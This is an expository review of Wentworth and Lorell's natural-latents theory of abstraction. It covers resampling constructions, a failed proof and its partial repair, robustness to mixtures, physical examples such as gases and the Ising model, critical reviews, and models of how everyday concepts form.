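The error bound in Wentworth and Lorell's general theorem from 2023 grows with the number of observables, so Alice did better to bundle her 1,000 rolls into two blocks. A thousand errors of 0.01 bits add up to 10 bits, which is more than most of the latents in these examples contain. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend grouping the observables into two or three large chunks, which they expect to give much better bounds.

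Grouping also makes the test harder to pass, since Alice loses more information when half the rolls are missing than when one is. For a coin whose bias could be anything, the redundancy errors total about 0.7 bits for a thousand single flips and about 1 bit for two blocks of 500. So for the exact bias, grouping doesn't reduce the total redundancy error.

Grouping flips or rolls into blocks also helps when mediation is only approximate. For example, if each flip depends slightly on the one before, the dependence inside a block no longer counts as an error. Large blocks can also come close to satisfying strong redundancy, which single flips or rolls usually fail.

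### Constructing a latent by resampling

In all these examples, somebody already had a candidate latent, such as a die's bias, and only had to test it. For an unfamiliar system, Alice would need a procedure that computes a latent from the distribution of the observables.

Wentworth's approach is to resample, which means discarding a variable and drawing a new value from its distribution given the other variables. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* describes an early version, using a collection of genomes as the example. Each round replaces one genome with a new one drawn to fit the rest. Wherever the other genomes all agree, the replacement will agree with them. If 10% of them carry a mutation, the replacement will carry it with a probability of roughly 10%. After many rounds with randomly chosen genomes, only highly redundant information should remain.

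The later version resamples every variable once, at the same time. With three observables it works as follows:

1. Start with the joint distribution P[X1, X2, X3] and the observed values of all three. The procedure needs no other input.
2. Draw X1′ from the distribution of X1 given the observed X2 and X3.
3. Draw X2′ given the observed X1 and X3, and X3′ given the observed X1 and X2. Each draw uses the original values and ignores the other new ones.
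4. Take the three new values together as the latent X′.

In symbols,

P[X′ | X] = P[X1′ | X2, X3] · P[X2′ | X1, X3] · P[X3′ | X1, X2]

where each factor is the original conditional distribution, evaluated at the new value.

Suppose the three observables are batches of 500 rolls of the same die. To get X1′, Alice looks at the 1,000 rolls in the other two batches, samples a bias that is plausible given those rolls, and simulates 500 rolls with it. She does the same for X2′ and X3′, sampling a new bias each time. Her latent is the list of all 1,500 simulated rolls.

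The dealer's two decks show why resampled observables can serve as a concept. If both cards are red, each determines the colour of the deck, so a replacement drawn given either card will also be red, but it will be an ace or a king at random. The new pair therefore preserves only the colour. More generally, if a natural latent exists, each observable contains the value of the latent along with some noise of its own. Resampling preserves the value, because the other observables determine it, and replaces the noise.

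### The universal natural latent conjecture

In 2023, Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever an approximate natural latent exists over X, the resampled X′ is one too, though perhaps not the best. They called this the universal natural latent conjecture. If it holds with good bounds, Alice can construct and test X′ instead of searching through every possible latent, and if X′ fails badly, she can stop looking.

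Wentworth and Lorell proved a version in June 2024, in *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*. First, they showed that small redundancy errors for X′ guarantee a small mediation error, so Alice only has to check redundancy. The proof relies on X1′ having exactly the same relationship to X2 and X3 as X1 has, so that one can be swapped for the other. Second, they showed that if any latent satisfies the conditions approximately, the redundancy error of X′ is at most a weighted sum of that latent's errors, with weights of 9 and 7. They call this competitive optimality, meaning that X′ may not be the best latent but can only be worse by a limited amount.

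The proof requires at least three observables and the strong form of redundancy, so it doesn't cover the two-variable case that the translation theorem uses. Wentworth and Lorell expected that a two-variable proof exists and has smaller constants, and invited readers to look for one.

They also ran the calculation on a system of normally distributed variables with a known natural latent. The known latent mediated exactly, and X′ had a mediation error of 0.001 bits. The strong redundancy errors were 2.139 bits for the known latent and 2.131 for X′, so resampling did about as well without using the known latent. Both redundancy errors are fairly large. Because of the weights, an error of 2.13 bits rules out only a latent whose errors are all below about 0.13 bits, so a much better latent than X′ could still exist.

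### Stochastic and deterministic latents

The 1,500 imaginary rolls carry information about the die, but they also contain fresh noise that nobody could work out from the real rolls. X′ can therefore satisfy only the looser kind of redundancy that tolerates noise, which Wentworth and Lorell call stochastic, and not the deterministic kind in the 2025 translation theorem:

Stochastic: I(Λ; X2 | X1) ≤ ε and I(Λ; X1 | X2) ≤ ε

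Deterministic: H(Λ | X1) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X2) ≤ ε

In *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024), Wentworth uses the bias of a die "to reasonable precision" as his example, because the exact bias would fail the deterministic conditions.

Alice can also guarantee less with stochastic latents, because irrelevant noise, such as the rainfall in Honolulu, can keep one latent from being a function of another. An earlier version of Wentworth and Lorell's paper, from March 2025, used stochastic latents, but they came to find the resulting caveats ugly and confusing. The deterministic version is cleaner but appears to cover fewer cases.

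In April 2025 they offered a $500 bounty for settling whether this loss of generality is real, that is, whether a deterministic natural latent must exist, with errors not much larger, whenever a stochastic one exists with small errors. When the errors are zero, it must, and the proof is easy.

Alfred Harwood, who later worked on the problem with Jeremy Gillen, illustrated the question with 32 coins. Each coin has a five-bit label, and the probability of heads rises in equal steps from 0 for the coin labelled 00000 to 1 for the coin labelled 11111. Somebody picks a coin and flips it in two batches of 200. The full label explains all the dependence between the batches, but neither batch is enough to determine the label's last few bits. Either batch is usually enough to determine the first bit, which indicates whether the coin favours heads. Harwood's idea was to keep the reliable bits and discard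 the noisy ones. He hadn't calculated how much dependence this would leave unexplained. Keeping only the first bit would leave a considerable amount, because the batches share more than two bits of information and the first bit can account for at most one.

If a latent is a function of X1 and X2, knowing both leaves no uncertainty about it, so H(Λ | X1) = I(Λ; X2 | X1), and the deterministic and stochastic errors are equal. The bounty question can therefore be restated as whether a latent that includes randomness can have much lower errors than every latent that doesn't.

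### A proof, a counterexample and a partial repair

Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof in August 2025. Its first step was to take a stochastic latent Λ and draw a new latent Λ′ from P[Λ | X2]. Since Λ′ depends on X1 only through X2, one of its redundancy errors is exactly zero, and the other errors take a simple form:

I(X1; X2 | Λ′) = I(X1; X2) − I(X1; Λ′)

I(X2; Λ′ | X1) = I(X2; Λ′) − I(X1; Λ′)

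The proof then used a Pareto-optimal latent, meaning one for which no error can fall without another rising. Applying this condition to small changes in the latent gives a set of equations. Wentworth and Lorell found that when one redundancy error was zero, the equations became simple enough to yield a deterministic latent.

All this depended on the new latent, Λ′, being nearly as good as the old one, Λ. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025) claimed to prove this. Its theorem stated that if both redundancy errors of Λ were at most ε, the remaining redundancy error of Λ′ was at most 9ε. The proof first shrank all the errors by replacing the latent with a constant most of the time. It then argued that KL divergence behaves like a squared distance when the errors are very small. Three steps, each of length at most √ε, led from one distribution to the other, so the squared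 distance between them was at most 9ε.

Gillen and Harwood found the mistake in October. KL divergence behaves like a squared distance only if the ratio of the probabilities that the two distributions assign to each outcome is close to 1. Shrinking the errors reduces both probabilities together, so their ratio doesn't change. Gillen and Harwood also had a counterexample in which the error grew more than tenfold, and they soon found a family of examples with no upper limit on the growth. These distributions put almost all their probability on a single outcome. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own numerical search and attributed them to rounding errors.

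So the claim that resampling conserves redundancy is false for KL divergence, and the proof for the bounty question fails because it depends on that claim. Wentworth and Lorell added a note to the online version of their 2025 paper saying the problem is still open. The translation theorem is unaffected because it assumes a deterministic latent. The 2024 theorem about X′ is also unaffected because its proof doesn't use the claim.

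Part of the argument still holds. Wentworth and Lorell proved that forcing a distribution to satisfy one redundancy condition and then the other gives a total KL error no greater than the sum of the errors from imposing each condition separately. This bound measures error from the original distribution, but the failed theorem needed a bound under the new one. Outcomes that are extremely rare in the original distribution add little to the original KL errors, but they can become much more common after resampling.

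Lorell then proved a repaired theorem at the end of October with another measure of error. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their average:

JS(U, V) = ½ D(U ‖ M) + ½ D(V ‖ M), where M = ½(U + V)

The square root of this measure is a true distance, so the argument by short steps works without any shrinking. Let ε1, ε2 and ε_med be the original errors in this measure. After Lorell redraws the latent from X1, one redundancy error is zero, the other is at most (2√ε1 + √ε2)², and the mediation error is at most (2√ε1 + √ε_med)². If all the original errors are 0.01, each new error is at most 0.09.

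Measuring errors with the Jensen–Shannon divergence restores the claim about resampling, but Wentworth and Lorell's other proofs rely heavily on KL errors adding up across independent variables, which Jensen–Shannon errors don't do. A Jensen–Shannon divergence also can't exceed 1 bit, so it can't distinguish a latent that misses a few bits from one that misses a million. Lorell has left open which measure the theory should use.

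Evidence on the bounty question is mildly encouraging. Harwood points out that two deterministic latents are always available. One is a copy of X1, which has no mediation error and a redundancy error of H(X1 | X2). The other is a constant, which has no redundancy error and a mediation error of I(X1; X2). For two fair bits, the copy has the smaller error if they disagree less than about 11% of the time, and the constant does better otherwise. Gillen searched numerically for the best deterministic and stochastic latents over a family of distributions. The total error of the best deterministic latent never seemed to be more than about twice that of the best stochastic one, and he got similar results for other families. A proof would need a lower bound on the stochastic latent's error, and nobody has supplied a general one.

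By July 2026, *approximate natural latents have exact prices* claimed to settle the Gaussian case, with errors that grow only linearly, but left the write-up for later. It placed the remaining difficulty near distributions that almost split into separate blocks, which Gaussian methods don't cover and where disagreement between Alice and Bob does the most damage.

### Tiny mixtures

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a 2024 post by Wentworth, shows that Alice's and Bob's latents can be very different even when their predictions are close.

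The example is a communication channel that takes in a million random bits, X1, and outputs a million bits, X2. If the channel works, X2 is an exact copy of X1, and if it is broken, X2 is random and independent of X1. Alice assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to the channel being broken, while Bob assigns the same probability to its working.

Alice can take the entire input, X1, as her latent, which mediates exactly. The output fails to reveal X1 with probability only 2⁻⁵⁰, in which case a million bits are missing, so the redundancy error is about 1,000,000 × 2⁻⁵⁰, or roughly a billionth of a bit. Bob can use a constant, which is perfectly redundant. Its mediation error is also about a billionth of a bit, because he thinks the input and output are almost certainly unrelated.

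Both latents satisfy the theory's conditions almost exactly, but one contains a million bits and the other contains none. The two sets of predictions differ by only about 50 bits of KL divergence in either direction. On matching strings, Bob's probability is about 2⁻⁵⁰ times Alice's, and on unrelated strings the ratio is reversed. With n bits and a probability of 2⁻ᵏ, the latents' errors are about n · 2⁻ᵏ, the predictions differ by about k bits, and the latents differ by n. The difference between the latents therefore can't be bounded in proportion to the disagreement about predictions. Requiring deterministic redundancy doesn't help, since the output nearly determines Alice's latent in that sense too.

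If Bob compares the first 50 bits of input and output and they all match, he will think it about as likely as not that the channel works. Ten more matching bits will make him nearly certain that it does, and he will then agree with Alice. His constant latent, which was almost perfectly natural before he looked, will then miss nearly all the information that the input and output share.

Several readers doubted that this was a defect. One compared it to a short paper with a decisive experiment, which can rightly change how researchers divide up a whole field. Another suggested that a realistic agent would keep two hypotheses about the channel, each with its own concepts and probability, rather than derive a single latent from the mixture. People do seem to think this way, but Alice would still have no guarantee, because the theorem has to cover a Bob who uses the constant.

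### Repairs for small disagreements

Wentworth considered using another measure of distance between predictions, or defining latents relative to one true distribution that both agents try to learn. The repair he developed furthest was to use only latents constructed by resampling. Alice's resampled latent is normally a copy of the million bits, but has a tiny chance of being random noise. Bob's is normally random noise, with a tiny chance of being a copy. The two latents still differ by about a million bits in how much information they contain, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each possible value of the latent implies about the input and output.

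A month later he added a proof that something like this always holds. If P and Q are the agents' distributions over n observables, the rules by which they generate their resampled latents satisfy

E D(P[X′ | X] ‖ Q[X′ | X]) ≤ n · D(P ‖ Q)

where E is the average over X under P. Each observable contributes one resampling rule, and two rules for the same observable can't differ by more than the full distributions do. For the channel, n is 2 and D is 50, which gives the 100 bits. Wentworth calls the bound mediocre because of the factor n, and suggests keeping the number of observables small. The bound also concerns the rules for generating latents and not the latents' contents, so Alice still can't recover her million bits from Bob's noise.

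Wentworth and Lorell later considered mixtures in which the weights can change. If the same latent stays approximately natural as the weights vary, it is approximately natural over each distribution in the mixture. Alice could use this to test whether her concept depends on her confidence in one hypothesis. Both latents in the channel example fail this test, because X1 isn't natural for a broken channel and the constant isn't natural for a working one.

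Wentworth prefers another way around the problem, based on Solomonoff induction. This is an idealised method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives a program of L bits a weight of 2⁻ᴸ. Program length takes over the role of entropy. Write K(x | y) for the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y. The naturality conditions then become, roughly,

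K(X1, X2 | Λ) ≈ K(X1 | Λ) + K(X2 | Λ)

K(Λ | X1) ≈ 0 and K(Λ | X2) ≈ 0

These conditions apply to the actual data, not to an agent's probabilities. If the channel's input and output are two identical strings of a million random bits, the shortest description of both stores the string once and copies it, whatever Bob expected beforehand. Any latent that makes the strings independent must contain nearly the whole string, so Bob can't use a constant as the latent. Differences in background assumptions still affect the description length, but only by the length of the extra program needed to express them, perhaps 50 bits out of a million.

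A reader objected that the Solomonoff version hardly deals with disagreement, because it requires both agents to have the same data. The objection has some merit. This version requires the agents to agree about what happened instead of about predictions, and that is easier when they share a record than when they are forecasting something neither has seen. It is also hard to use in practice, because no algorithm can compute K in general.

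### The cost of high-dimensional data

Even the ordinary version is hard to compute. A complete probability table for two black-and-white pictures of ten by ten pixels would have 2²⁰⁰ entries. Resampling avoids the table if Alice has a model that can fill in one part of the data from the rest, because she then needs only one draw for each observable. But to check whether the result is natural, she has to estimate conditional information between large collections of variables, which is hard to do from samples. The resulting latent is also as large as the original data. In the die example, 1,500 imaginary rolls stand in for a bias with five free probabilities, and she would still have to compress the rolls to read the bias.

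Computation is simpler for Gaussian data, because every quantity follows from the covariances by linear algebra. For other data, *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* suggests maximising the sum of I(Xi; Λ) over all the observables while keeping the latent's entropy small. A bit shared by two observables counts twice in this sum and a bit in only one counts once, so with a suitable penalty on entropy the search favours shared information. According to the post, this should be easier than optimising mediation and redundancy directly.

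A closely related quantity measures mediation itself:

I(X1; Λ) + I(X2; Λ) − I(X1, X2; Λ) = I(X1; X2) − I(X1; X2 | Λ)

The right-hand side is the amount of dependence that the latent explains. Greg Ver Steeg and Aram Galstyan's correlation explanation method searches high-dimensional data for latents that make this amount large. A reader of *two classical answers to what do two variables share* recommended the method for this purpose. It doesn't impose redundancy, so anyone using it to look for natural latents would have to test for redundancy separately.

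Neural networks can also learn to approximately separate shared from private information. *Lossy Common Information in a Learnable Gray-Wyner Network* (de Andrade, Harell and Bajić, 2026) describes an image codec with three channels, trained to separate what several vision tasks have in common from what is specific to each. The design comes from the same branch of information theory as Wyner's common information. Its purpose is to avoid storing the same information twice, and a codec can do that well without satisfying the naturality conditions closely enough for the translation theorem to be useful.

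## Where natural latents occur in physical systems

A method for computing natural latents is useful only if real systems have good ones. Wentworth and Lorell looked first in physics, where it is sometimes possible to show that every observer will end up with the same few variables. In their territory-first approach, they search for properties of a physical system that make one summary of it the best available to any kind of mind. *The Plan − 2025 Update* uses a box of gas as its standard example.

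### The ideal gas

The molecules of an ideal gas interact only when they collide, and each collision multiplies an observer's uncertainty about their velocities. If the factor is 100, an observer who initially knows the velocities to one part in 10³⁰ has no useful information about them after 15 collisions. A molecule in ordinary air collides that many times in about two nanoseconds.

In a box of gas, collisions don't change the total energy, the number of molecules or the size of the box. After a short time, the best available prediction of the velocities is the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, a spread of speeds that depends only on the average energy per molecule. Nate Soares, who had worked on the same idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes this distribution as a plateau. As an observer learns physics, her predictions of one molecule's velocity in the distant future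 improve until she reaches it. After that, more intelligence doesn't improve her predictions unless she can simulate the entire box exactly.

Wentworth and Lorell check both naturality conditions for the energy of an isolated gas, using two snapshots taken at well-separated times. An observer can calculate the energy from either snapshot, so redundancy holds. Once she knows the energy, the other details of the first snapshot don't help her predict the second, so mediation holds too.

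Near equilibrium, the same reasoning works across space. The temperature is uniform, so any chunk is enough to estimate it. A cubic millimetre of air contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ molecules, enough to determine the temperature to within a few parts in a billion. Like the exact bias of a coin, the exact temperature has a redundancy error of about half a bit for each of two equal chunks. But if the temperature isn't known beforehand, the chunks share roughly 25 bits of information about it, so the error is small by comparison.

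The exact total energy is a worse choice if the chunks are the two halves of the box, because once the total is known, the energy in one half determines the energy in the other. The exact frequency of a die's faces failed for the same reason. The problem shrinks when the chunks are a tiny part of the gas. Soares gives the example that if two dice add up to 5, neither can be a six, but if two thousand dice add up to 5,000, you can learn almost nothing about any one die from the total beyond the average.

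For a gas to have natural latents, it must be mixing, which means that approximate knowledge of its starting state eventually stops helping to predict its later state. Mixing is a stronger property than ergodicity, which means that nearly every trajectory eventually comes close to every possible state. A reader who objected to Wentworth and Lorell's loose use of the word "chaos" argued that statistical mechanics needs only ergodicity, but ergodicity is too weak for natural latents. A point that moves around a circle in steps of an irrational angle is ergodic, yet an observer who knows its starting position to three decimal places will know its position that well forever.

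In exact Newtonian mechanics, however, a perfectly precise snapshot determines every later one, so no information disappears and the energy doesn't mediate between snapshots. The energy is a natural latent only if the snapshots have limited precision or outside noise affects the gas. Every real observer meets this requirement by a huge margin, so the conclusion seems safe, but the argument relies on a fact about observers as well as facts about the gas.

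### Different parts, different latents

If the gas is in a piston that can expand, heat up or leak, measuring one chunk gives the temperature T, the pressure P and the number of molecules per unit volume n everywhere else in the piston. These three together are a natural latent over distant chunks at a given moment. The ideal gas law, P = nkT, where k is a constant, gives any one of them from the other two, so any pair is an equivalent latent. All three can change over time, so the latent for one moment needn't be the latent for the next.

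When two gas-filled pistons push against each other, they settle at the same pressure but may differ in temperature and density. Pressure alone is therefore the natural latent across the pair, while each piston still has its own fuller latent. If the pistons exchange heat instead of pushing, they share a temperature.

A wooden chair has two natural latents. The first is the chair's position and orientation at a given moment, which can be worked out from any one part if the chair's shape is known. The second is the shape itself, which stays the same over time and can be worked out from the parts at any moment. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that these two latents together make the chair a single object. The parts also share a temperature and vibrate together, so strictly the position and orientation are a natural latent only after conditioning on heat and sound.

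### The Telephone Theorem

In 2021, Wentworth generalised the gas example into the Telephone Theorem, named after the game in which people whisper a message down a line. Physical influence is local, so a toaster's heat reaches a distant thermometer only through the layers of air in between. Each layer is a Markov blanket, a boundary through which any influence of one side on the other must pass. The toaster's state is the original message, M0, and the states of the successive layers are M1, M2 and so on. These states form a Markov chain, in which each state depends on earlier ones only through the state just before it.

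Let fₙ(Mₙ) = P[M0 | Mₙ], which is everything that layer n reveals about the original message. The theorem states that in the limit of many layers,

fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁)

so whatever information survives must pass unchanged from one layer to the next. The proof has four steps.

1. I(M0; Mₙ) never increases with n, because each layer gets all its information about M0 from the layer before.
2. It can't fall below zero either, so it approaches a limit. Far enough along, the loss between layer n and any later layer n + k is smaller than any chosen ε.
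3. That loss equals I(M0; Mₙ | Mₙ₊ₖ), by the chain rule.
4. Someone who has the later layer therefore learns almost nothing more about M0 from the earlier one. The two layers imply nearly the same distribution over M0, which is what the equation states.

If each player passes on a one-bit message with a 1% chance of reversing it, the first listener has 0.92 bits of information about the original. The tenth has 0.56 bits and the hundredth has about 0.01. Anything the players pass on perfectly, perhaps the length of a sentence, reaches every listener unchanged.

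The equation only has to hold in the limit, and Wentworth gives an example where it never holds exactly. Someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, then two more to match each of those, and so on, with a random error of typical size σ in every cut. The average lengths of successive generations get closer and closer together, because the errors cancel out over more and more strings. The average stays within about σ of the original length, however many generations are cut.

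The result also depends on where the layers lie. In his 2022 interview on AXRP, Wentworth discusses a house with one antenna that beams out *The Simpsons* and another that beams out the residents' heart rates. The message that survives depends on which beam the layers follow. He suggests dropping the layers and looking for regions that share information, such as the cone of air that carries the episode.

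The theory of natural latents restates the theorem in terms of redundancy. If a quantity passes unchanged through many layers, an observer can read it from any of them, so it is a redund over the layers. The constraint f1(X1) = f2(X2) that defines an exact redund has the same form as the equation above. If the quantity also mediates between distant layers, it accounts for all the information that travels between them. This version doesn't require the observables to be arranged in a line. The match is imperfect because information can survive indefinitely without meeting the strict redundancy condition. In the string example, the original string predicts the eventual average only to within about σ.

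### Timescale separation

A Markov chain that mixes quickly in some respects and slowly in others has a natural latent at intermediate times. One example is a molecule in a box with two chambers joined by a pinhole. Each chamber has eight cells, and the molecule is equally likely to start in any of the 16. At each step, it has a 0.1% chance of moving to a random cell in the other chamber. Otherwise, it is equally likely to stay put or jump to a random cell in its own chamber.

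Let X1 be its starting cell and X2 its cell some number of steps later. The candidate latent is the chamber it started in.

| Steps between X1 and X2 | Information shared (bits) | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77 | 0.78 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.92 | less than 0.00001 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | about 0 | about 0 | 1.00 |

After one step, the molecule may well still be in its starting cell, so the chamber leaves much of the dependence unexplained. After ten steps, the starting chamber still helps predict where the molecule is, but the starting cell almost certainly adds nothing, so the chamber is a good natural latent. After 10,000 steps, the starting chamber doesn't help either, so the two observables are independent and the natural latent is a constant.

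The chamber can change, unlike a conserved quantity, but it has to change much more slowly than everything else. This makes the example a better model than the ideal gas for most of the things people have words for. It works only because the two timescales are far apart. If the pinhole were a wide doorway, there would be no interval in which the molecule's position still depended on its starting chamber but no longer on its starting cell.

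### The Ising model

The Ising model is a simplified model of a magnet as a square grid of tiny magnets, which each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. Wentworth and Lorell use large patches that are far apart as the observables, because neighbouring magnets influence each other directly.

When the tendency to align is weak, distant patches are nearly independent, and a constant is a natural latent. When it is strong, most of the grid settles on one direction. Any large patch reveals that direction, and distant patches are nearly independent given it. The natural latent is then a single bit, up or down.

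In the exact solution of the model with no outside magnetic field, the change happens at a critical temperature. Above that temperature, the magnets have no overall direction. At 12% below it, about 96% of them point the same way. Close to the critical temperature, correlations fade very slowly with distance, so patches have to be extremely far apart for either latent to work well.

Wentworth and Lorell define a phase change as a change in which variables are natural latents, not just in the values of those variables. When a gas freezes, for example, its pieces go from sharing only a temperature, pressure and density to also sharing a position, an orientation and a lasting shape. An observer who still tracked only the gas's variables would miss most of the information that one piece of the solid carries about another.

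### Soares's review

In 2023, before Wentworth and Lorell published the natural-latents theorem, Soares reviewed Wentworth's earlier mathematics. Soares also hoped that ordinary concepts resemble energy in a gas, but he thought the technical results supported this idea much less than Wentworth claimed.

Soares's main target was a theorem about Wentworth's early version of resampling, illustrated with genomes. In the theorem, resampling is applied to infinitely many variables, and F is everything that resampling preserves. The theorem states that, given F, the information that any finite-entropy summary of the system shares with variables further and further along the list approaches zero. Soares found a case where the information in the infinite system differs from the limit of the finite cases. He complained that nothing about windows therefore follows from the theorem, because there are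 only finitely many windows. He considered this flaw fatal, though he thought somebody could probably repair the result.

Natural latents largely answer this objection because they don't require any quantity to go to infinity. With two batches of 500 windows as the observables, the bound of ε_med + 2ε_red applies directly, and anyone who can estimate the errors knows what it guarantees.

Soares also examined a set of results related to maximum entropy, the principle of choosing the least committal distribution that fits the known averages. Wentworth hoped to show that information at a distance always leads to distributions of the form

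P[x | Θ] = h(x) · exp[θ₁g₁(x) + … + θ_D g_D(x)] / Z(Θ)

Here the g's are a few measurable features, the θ's are their weights, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a gas, the feature is the energy and its weight is −1/kT. Such distributions would be far easier to compute with than arbitrary ones. The Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem derives this form, under some conditions, from the existence of a summary that stays the same size however much data there is. Wentworth extended the theorem to variables linked in a sparse network, allowing a few exceptions.

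Soares replied that the existence of the small summary was what needed explaining, so assuming it came close to assuming the conclusion. A small set of underlying parameters doesn't guarantee that a small summary of the data captures all the information the data contain about them. Wentworth agreed that this was a big gap. His proposed proof that the surviving information has this form also failed, and he told Chan, Lang and Jenner that he was 80% confident the statement itself was false.

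The theory of natural latents no longer needs the exponential form, but it only partly answers Soares's question. Redundancy requires each chunk to reveal the latent, which was once a hidden assumption and is now a condition Alice can test. The theory still doesn't predict which systems will meet that condition, which is mainly what Soares wanted to know.

### Chan, Lang and Jenner's review

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner wrote out full proofs of the Telephone Theorem and the extended Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, though they left a few technical conditions of the second to settle. Their 2023 review then listed what the theory lacked, and Wentworth accepted most of the list.

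The reviewers shared Soares's concern about infinite limits and explained it with a gear. How fast the gear turns matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy, so a theory about infinite distances would treat the speed as noise. Natural latents solve the formal problem, because the observables can be two patches of the gear or two views of it from across the room, but the analyst then has to choose the scale. The reviewers also asked whether the world has clearly separate levels of abstraction. The two-chamber box does, because its pinhole is small, but no theorem shows that most systems are like it.

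They also pointed out that the Telephone Theorem doesn't imply that the surviving summary is small, since it applies equally to a chain that loses nothing. Wentworth, who had sometimes cited the theorem for that claim, admitted that he had been overexcited and had relied on intuitions from physics. Natural latents don't have to be small either. A working channel that copies a million random bits has a natural latent of a million bits.

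A third objection concerned the choice of variables. Physicists can describe two particles by their positions, or by their centre of mass and the distance between them. If the positions are correlated Gaussian variables with equal spread, they share information, but their average and difference are independent. The second description is just as complete, yet the redundancy disappears. Wentworth replied that the local structure of physics favours variables that each belong to one patch of space. The reviewers weren't convinced, because the centre of mass is a reasonable variable that spans many patches. Natural latents don't settle this either, because the translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on the observables. In a gas, many choices of chunks give the same latent, but this result only covers local chunks.

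The reviewers' fourth concern was that information theory does not account for how a mind encodes what it knows. For example, a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse can scramble a message and preserve all its information, yet nobody can use the result. The translation theorem does not account for encoding either, as the catalogue of tree types illustrated. *The Plan − 2025 Update* still lists natural representations and the form of high-level laws among the unsolved problems.

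The work has become more rigorous. The translation theorem has a short, complete proof, while the earlier claims about redundancy had only proof sketches. The reviewers also wanted experiments. Wentworth had reported that he and a collaborator tried to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simulated world of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, and that this basically didn't work. This result is awkward because a small world with known laws should be a good place to start.

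### Heat, trees and promises

The gas example gives a reason to expect different observers to converge on conserved quantities and on things that change slowly compared with their surroundings. A particular tree, for instance, keeps its shape and location from day to day while its molecules jostle at random, so any observer who wants to predict where the branches will be tomorrow can use those variables.

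Species look highly redundant because almost any leaf carries the genome of its species. The general concept of a tree is different because trees aren't a single evolutionary branch. An oak is more closely related to a strawberry plant than to a pine, so an observer who started from genomes could do without the concept, while one who started from height and wood would find it immediately. Wentworth says on AXRP that physical concepts such as a water bottle may require a lot of data about our particular world in addition to the theory.

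The closest example to promises that Wentworth and Lorell discuss is laws. Laws can be a candidate for a concept that the environment determines, even though people choose them, because many citizens, police officers and courts act on the same laws. An alien who modelled enough of these people separately would therefore find the laws in each group. Nobody can change the laws just by thinking about them differently, because many other people would have to behave differently too. Wentworth and Lorell check only redundancy here and set mediation aside. Redundancy would be enough for translation if the alien's own latents mediate, but it doesn't show that the laws are a natural latent.

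A promise is more fragile, since it may exist only in two people's memories, and redundancy fails if one of them forgets. No physical law preserves it, so any stability it has comes from memories, habits and written records. An alien could probably infer promises from how people behave, but the physics of gases gives no particular reason to expect that.

One reader of Wentworth and Lorell's examples objected that heat and cakes have little in common apart from the formalism. Heat spreads by universal local laws, while "cake" groups things that people happen to make and name. A defender of the theory agreed that there seemed to be a real difference, perhaps like that between adjectives and nouns. A critic of the 2025 plan similarly objected to treating a particular rigid body and a whole category, such as trees, as the same sort of thing.

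The objection weakens the argument from physics, though it doesn't affect the translation theorem. In a gas, the laws of motion explain why the two conditions hold, and that explanation applies even to observers we have never encountered. For cakes, someone has to check the conditions case by case, and if they hold, it is because of recipes and human tastes. Soares expected that a definition loose enough to include windows would admit a great many natural abstractions, and that which ones a mind uses would depend heavily on its architecture, training and goals.

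## Building everyday concepts out of natural latents

A natural latent summarises what the observables in one fixed set have in common. This is enough for the temperature of a gas, but concepts such as "dog" and "transistor" involve several sets of observables, each with its own latent.

An observer can usually recognise a dog from its face, fur, bark or genome. Wentworth and Lorell therefore treat the label "dog" as a natural latent over the features of one animal, assuming that many of those features are roughly independent once the observer knows the label. The general properties of dogs are a separate latent. One animal can't reveal them because it might be atypical, with three legs for example, so they take random sets of 1,000 or 10,000 dogs as the observables. Any set of that size gives nearly the same statistics.

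The general properties of dogs include the consensus dog genome, which takes up about 1.2 gigabytes. Nobody remembers that much, so Wentworth and Lorell concede that saving memory can't explain why people use this latent. People apparently treat it as a placeholder, assuming that dogs resemble one another because of some common set of properties while knowing only a few of them. Wentworth and Lorell regard it as an open question why minds organise knowledge this way.

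Work on natural latents has so far produced two constructions for building richer concepts from several latents. One sorts things into categories, and the other divides a summary into parts.

### Sorting drinks into categories

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, Wentworth and Lorell's model of categories, begins with a customer who points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for one of those. The bartender makes a new one, and it matches what she expected. If he had sorted drinks by alcohol content and she by colour, she might have pointed at a blue drink and received a pink one. They can't exchange nearly enough examples to learn each other's categories by brute force, so their categories must match for some other reason.

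Both are Solomonoff inductors, so they favour the shortest programs that could have produced their data. A string of bits, xi, describes each drink in full. The customer and the bartender each try to separate a shared string Λ, which works like a recipe, from strings φi that record the accidental details of each drink. A computer that both of them use, TM, rebuilds the drinks, so that TM(Λ, φi) = xi. The recipe is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

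Mediation: Λ, φ1, …, φn together are within ε bits of the shortest strings that rebuild all the drinks.

Redundancy: for each drink separately, Λ and some φ′i together are within ε′ bits of the shortest pair that rebuilds it.

A complete description of every drink in the bar satisfies mediation, because each φi then only has to give a position in the list. An empty recipe satisfies redundancy. If Λ mediates and Λ′ is redundant, then

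K(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x))

so a short program computes Λ′ from Λ. This is the theorem that a mediator determines a redund, with program length in place of entropy. If two recipes each meet both conditions, a short program converts either into the other.

Suppose the bar serves only shots of vodka. The customer and the bartender examine the same shots, and each finds a recipe that is natural over them. The bartender makes another shot by running his recipe with fresh random details. Because a short program turns his recipe into hers, her recipe describes the new shot about as concisely as it describes the old ones. She therefore gets what she thinks of as a shot of vodka, rather than something unrelated like the giraffe in Wentworth and Lorell's example.

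A real bar serves several types of drink, so the customer and the bartender also have to agree on which drinks belong together. In the model, they look for a way to divide the drinks into independent groups, each with its own natural latent. Groups are independent if describing them together takes about as many bits as describing them separately. With eight drinks, they might find one recipe for drinks 1, 2, 5 and 7, another for 3 and 4, and a third for 6 and 8.

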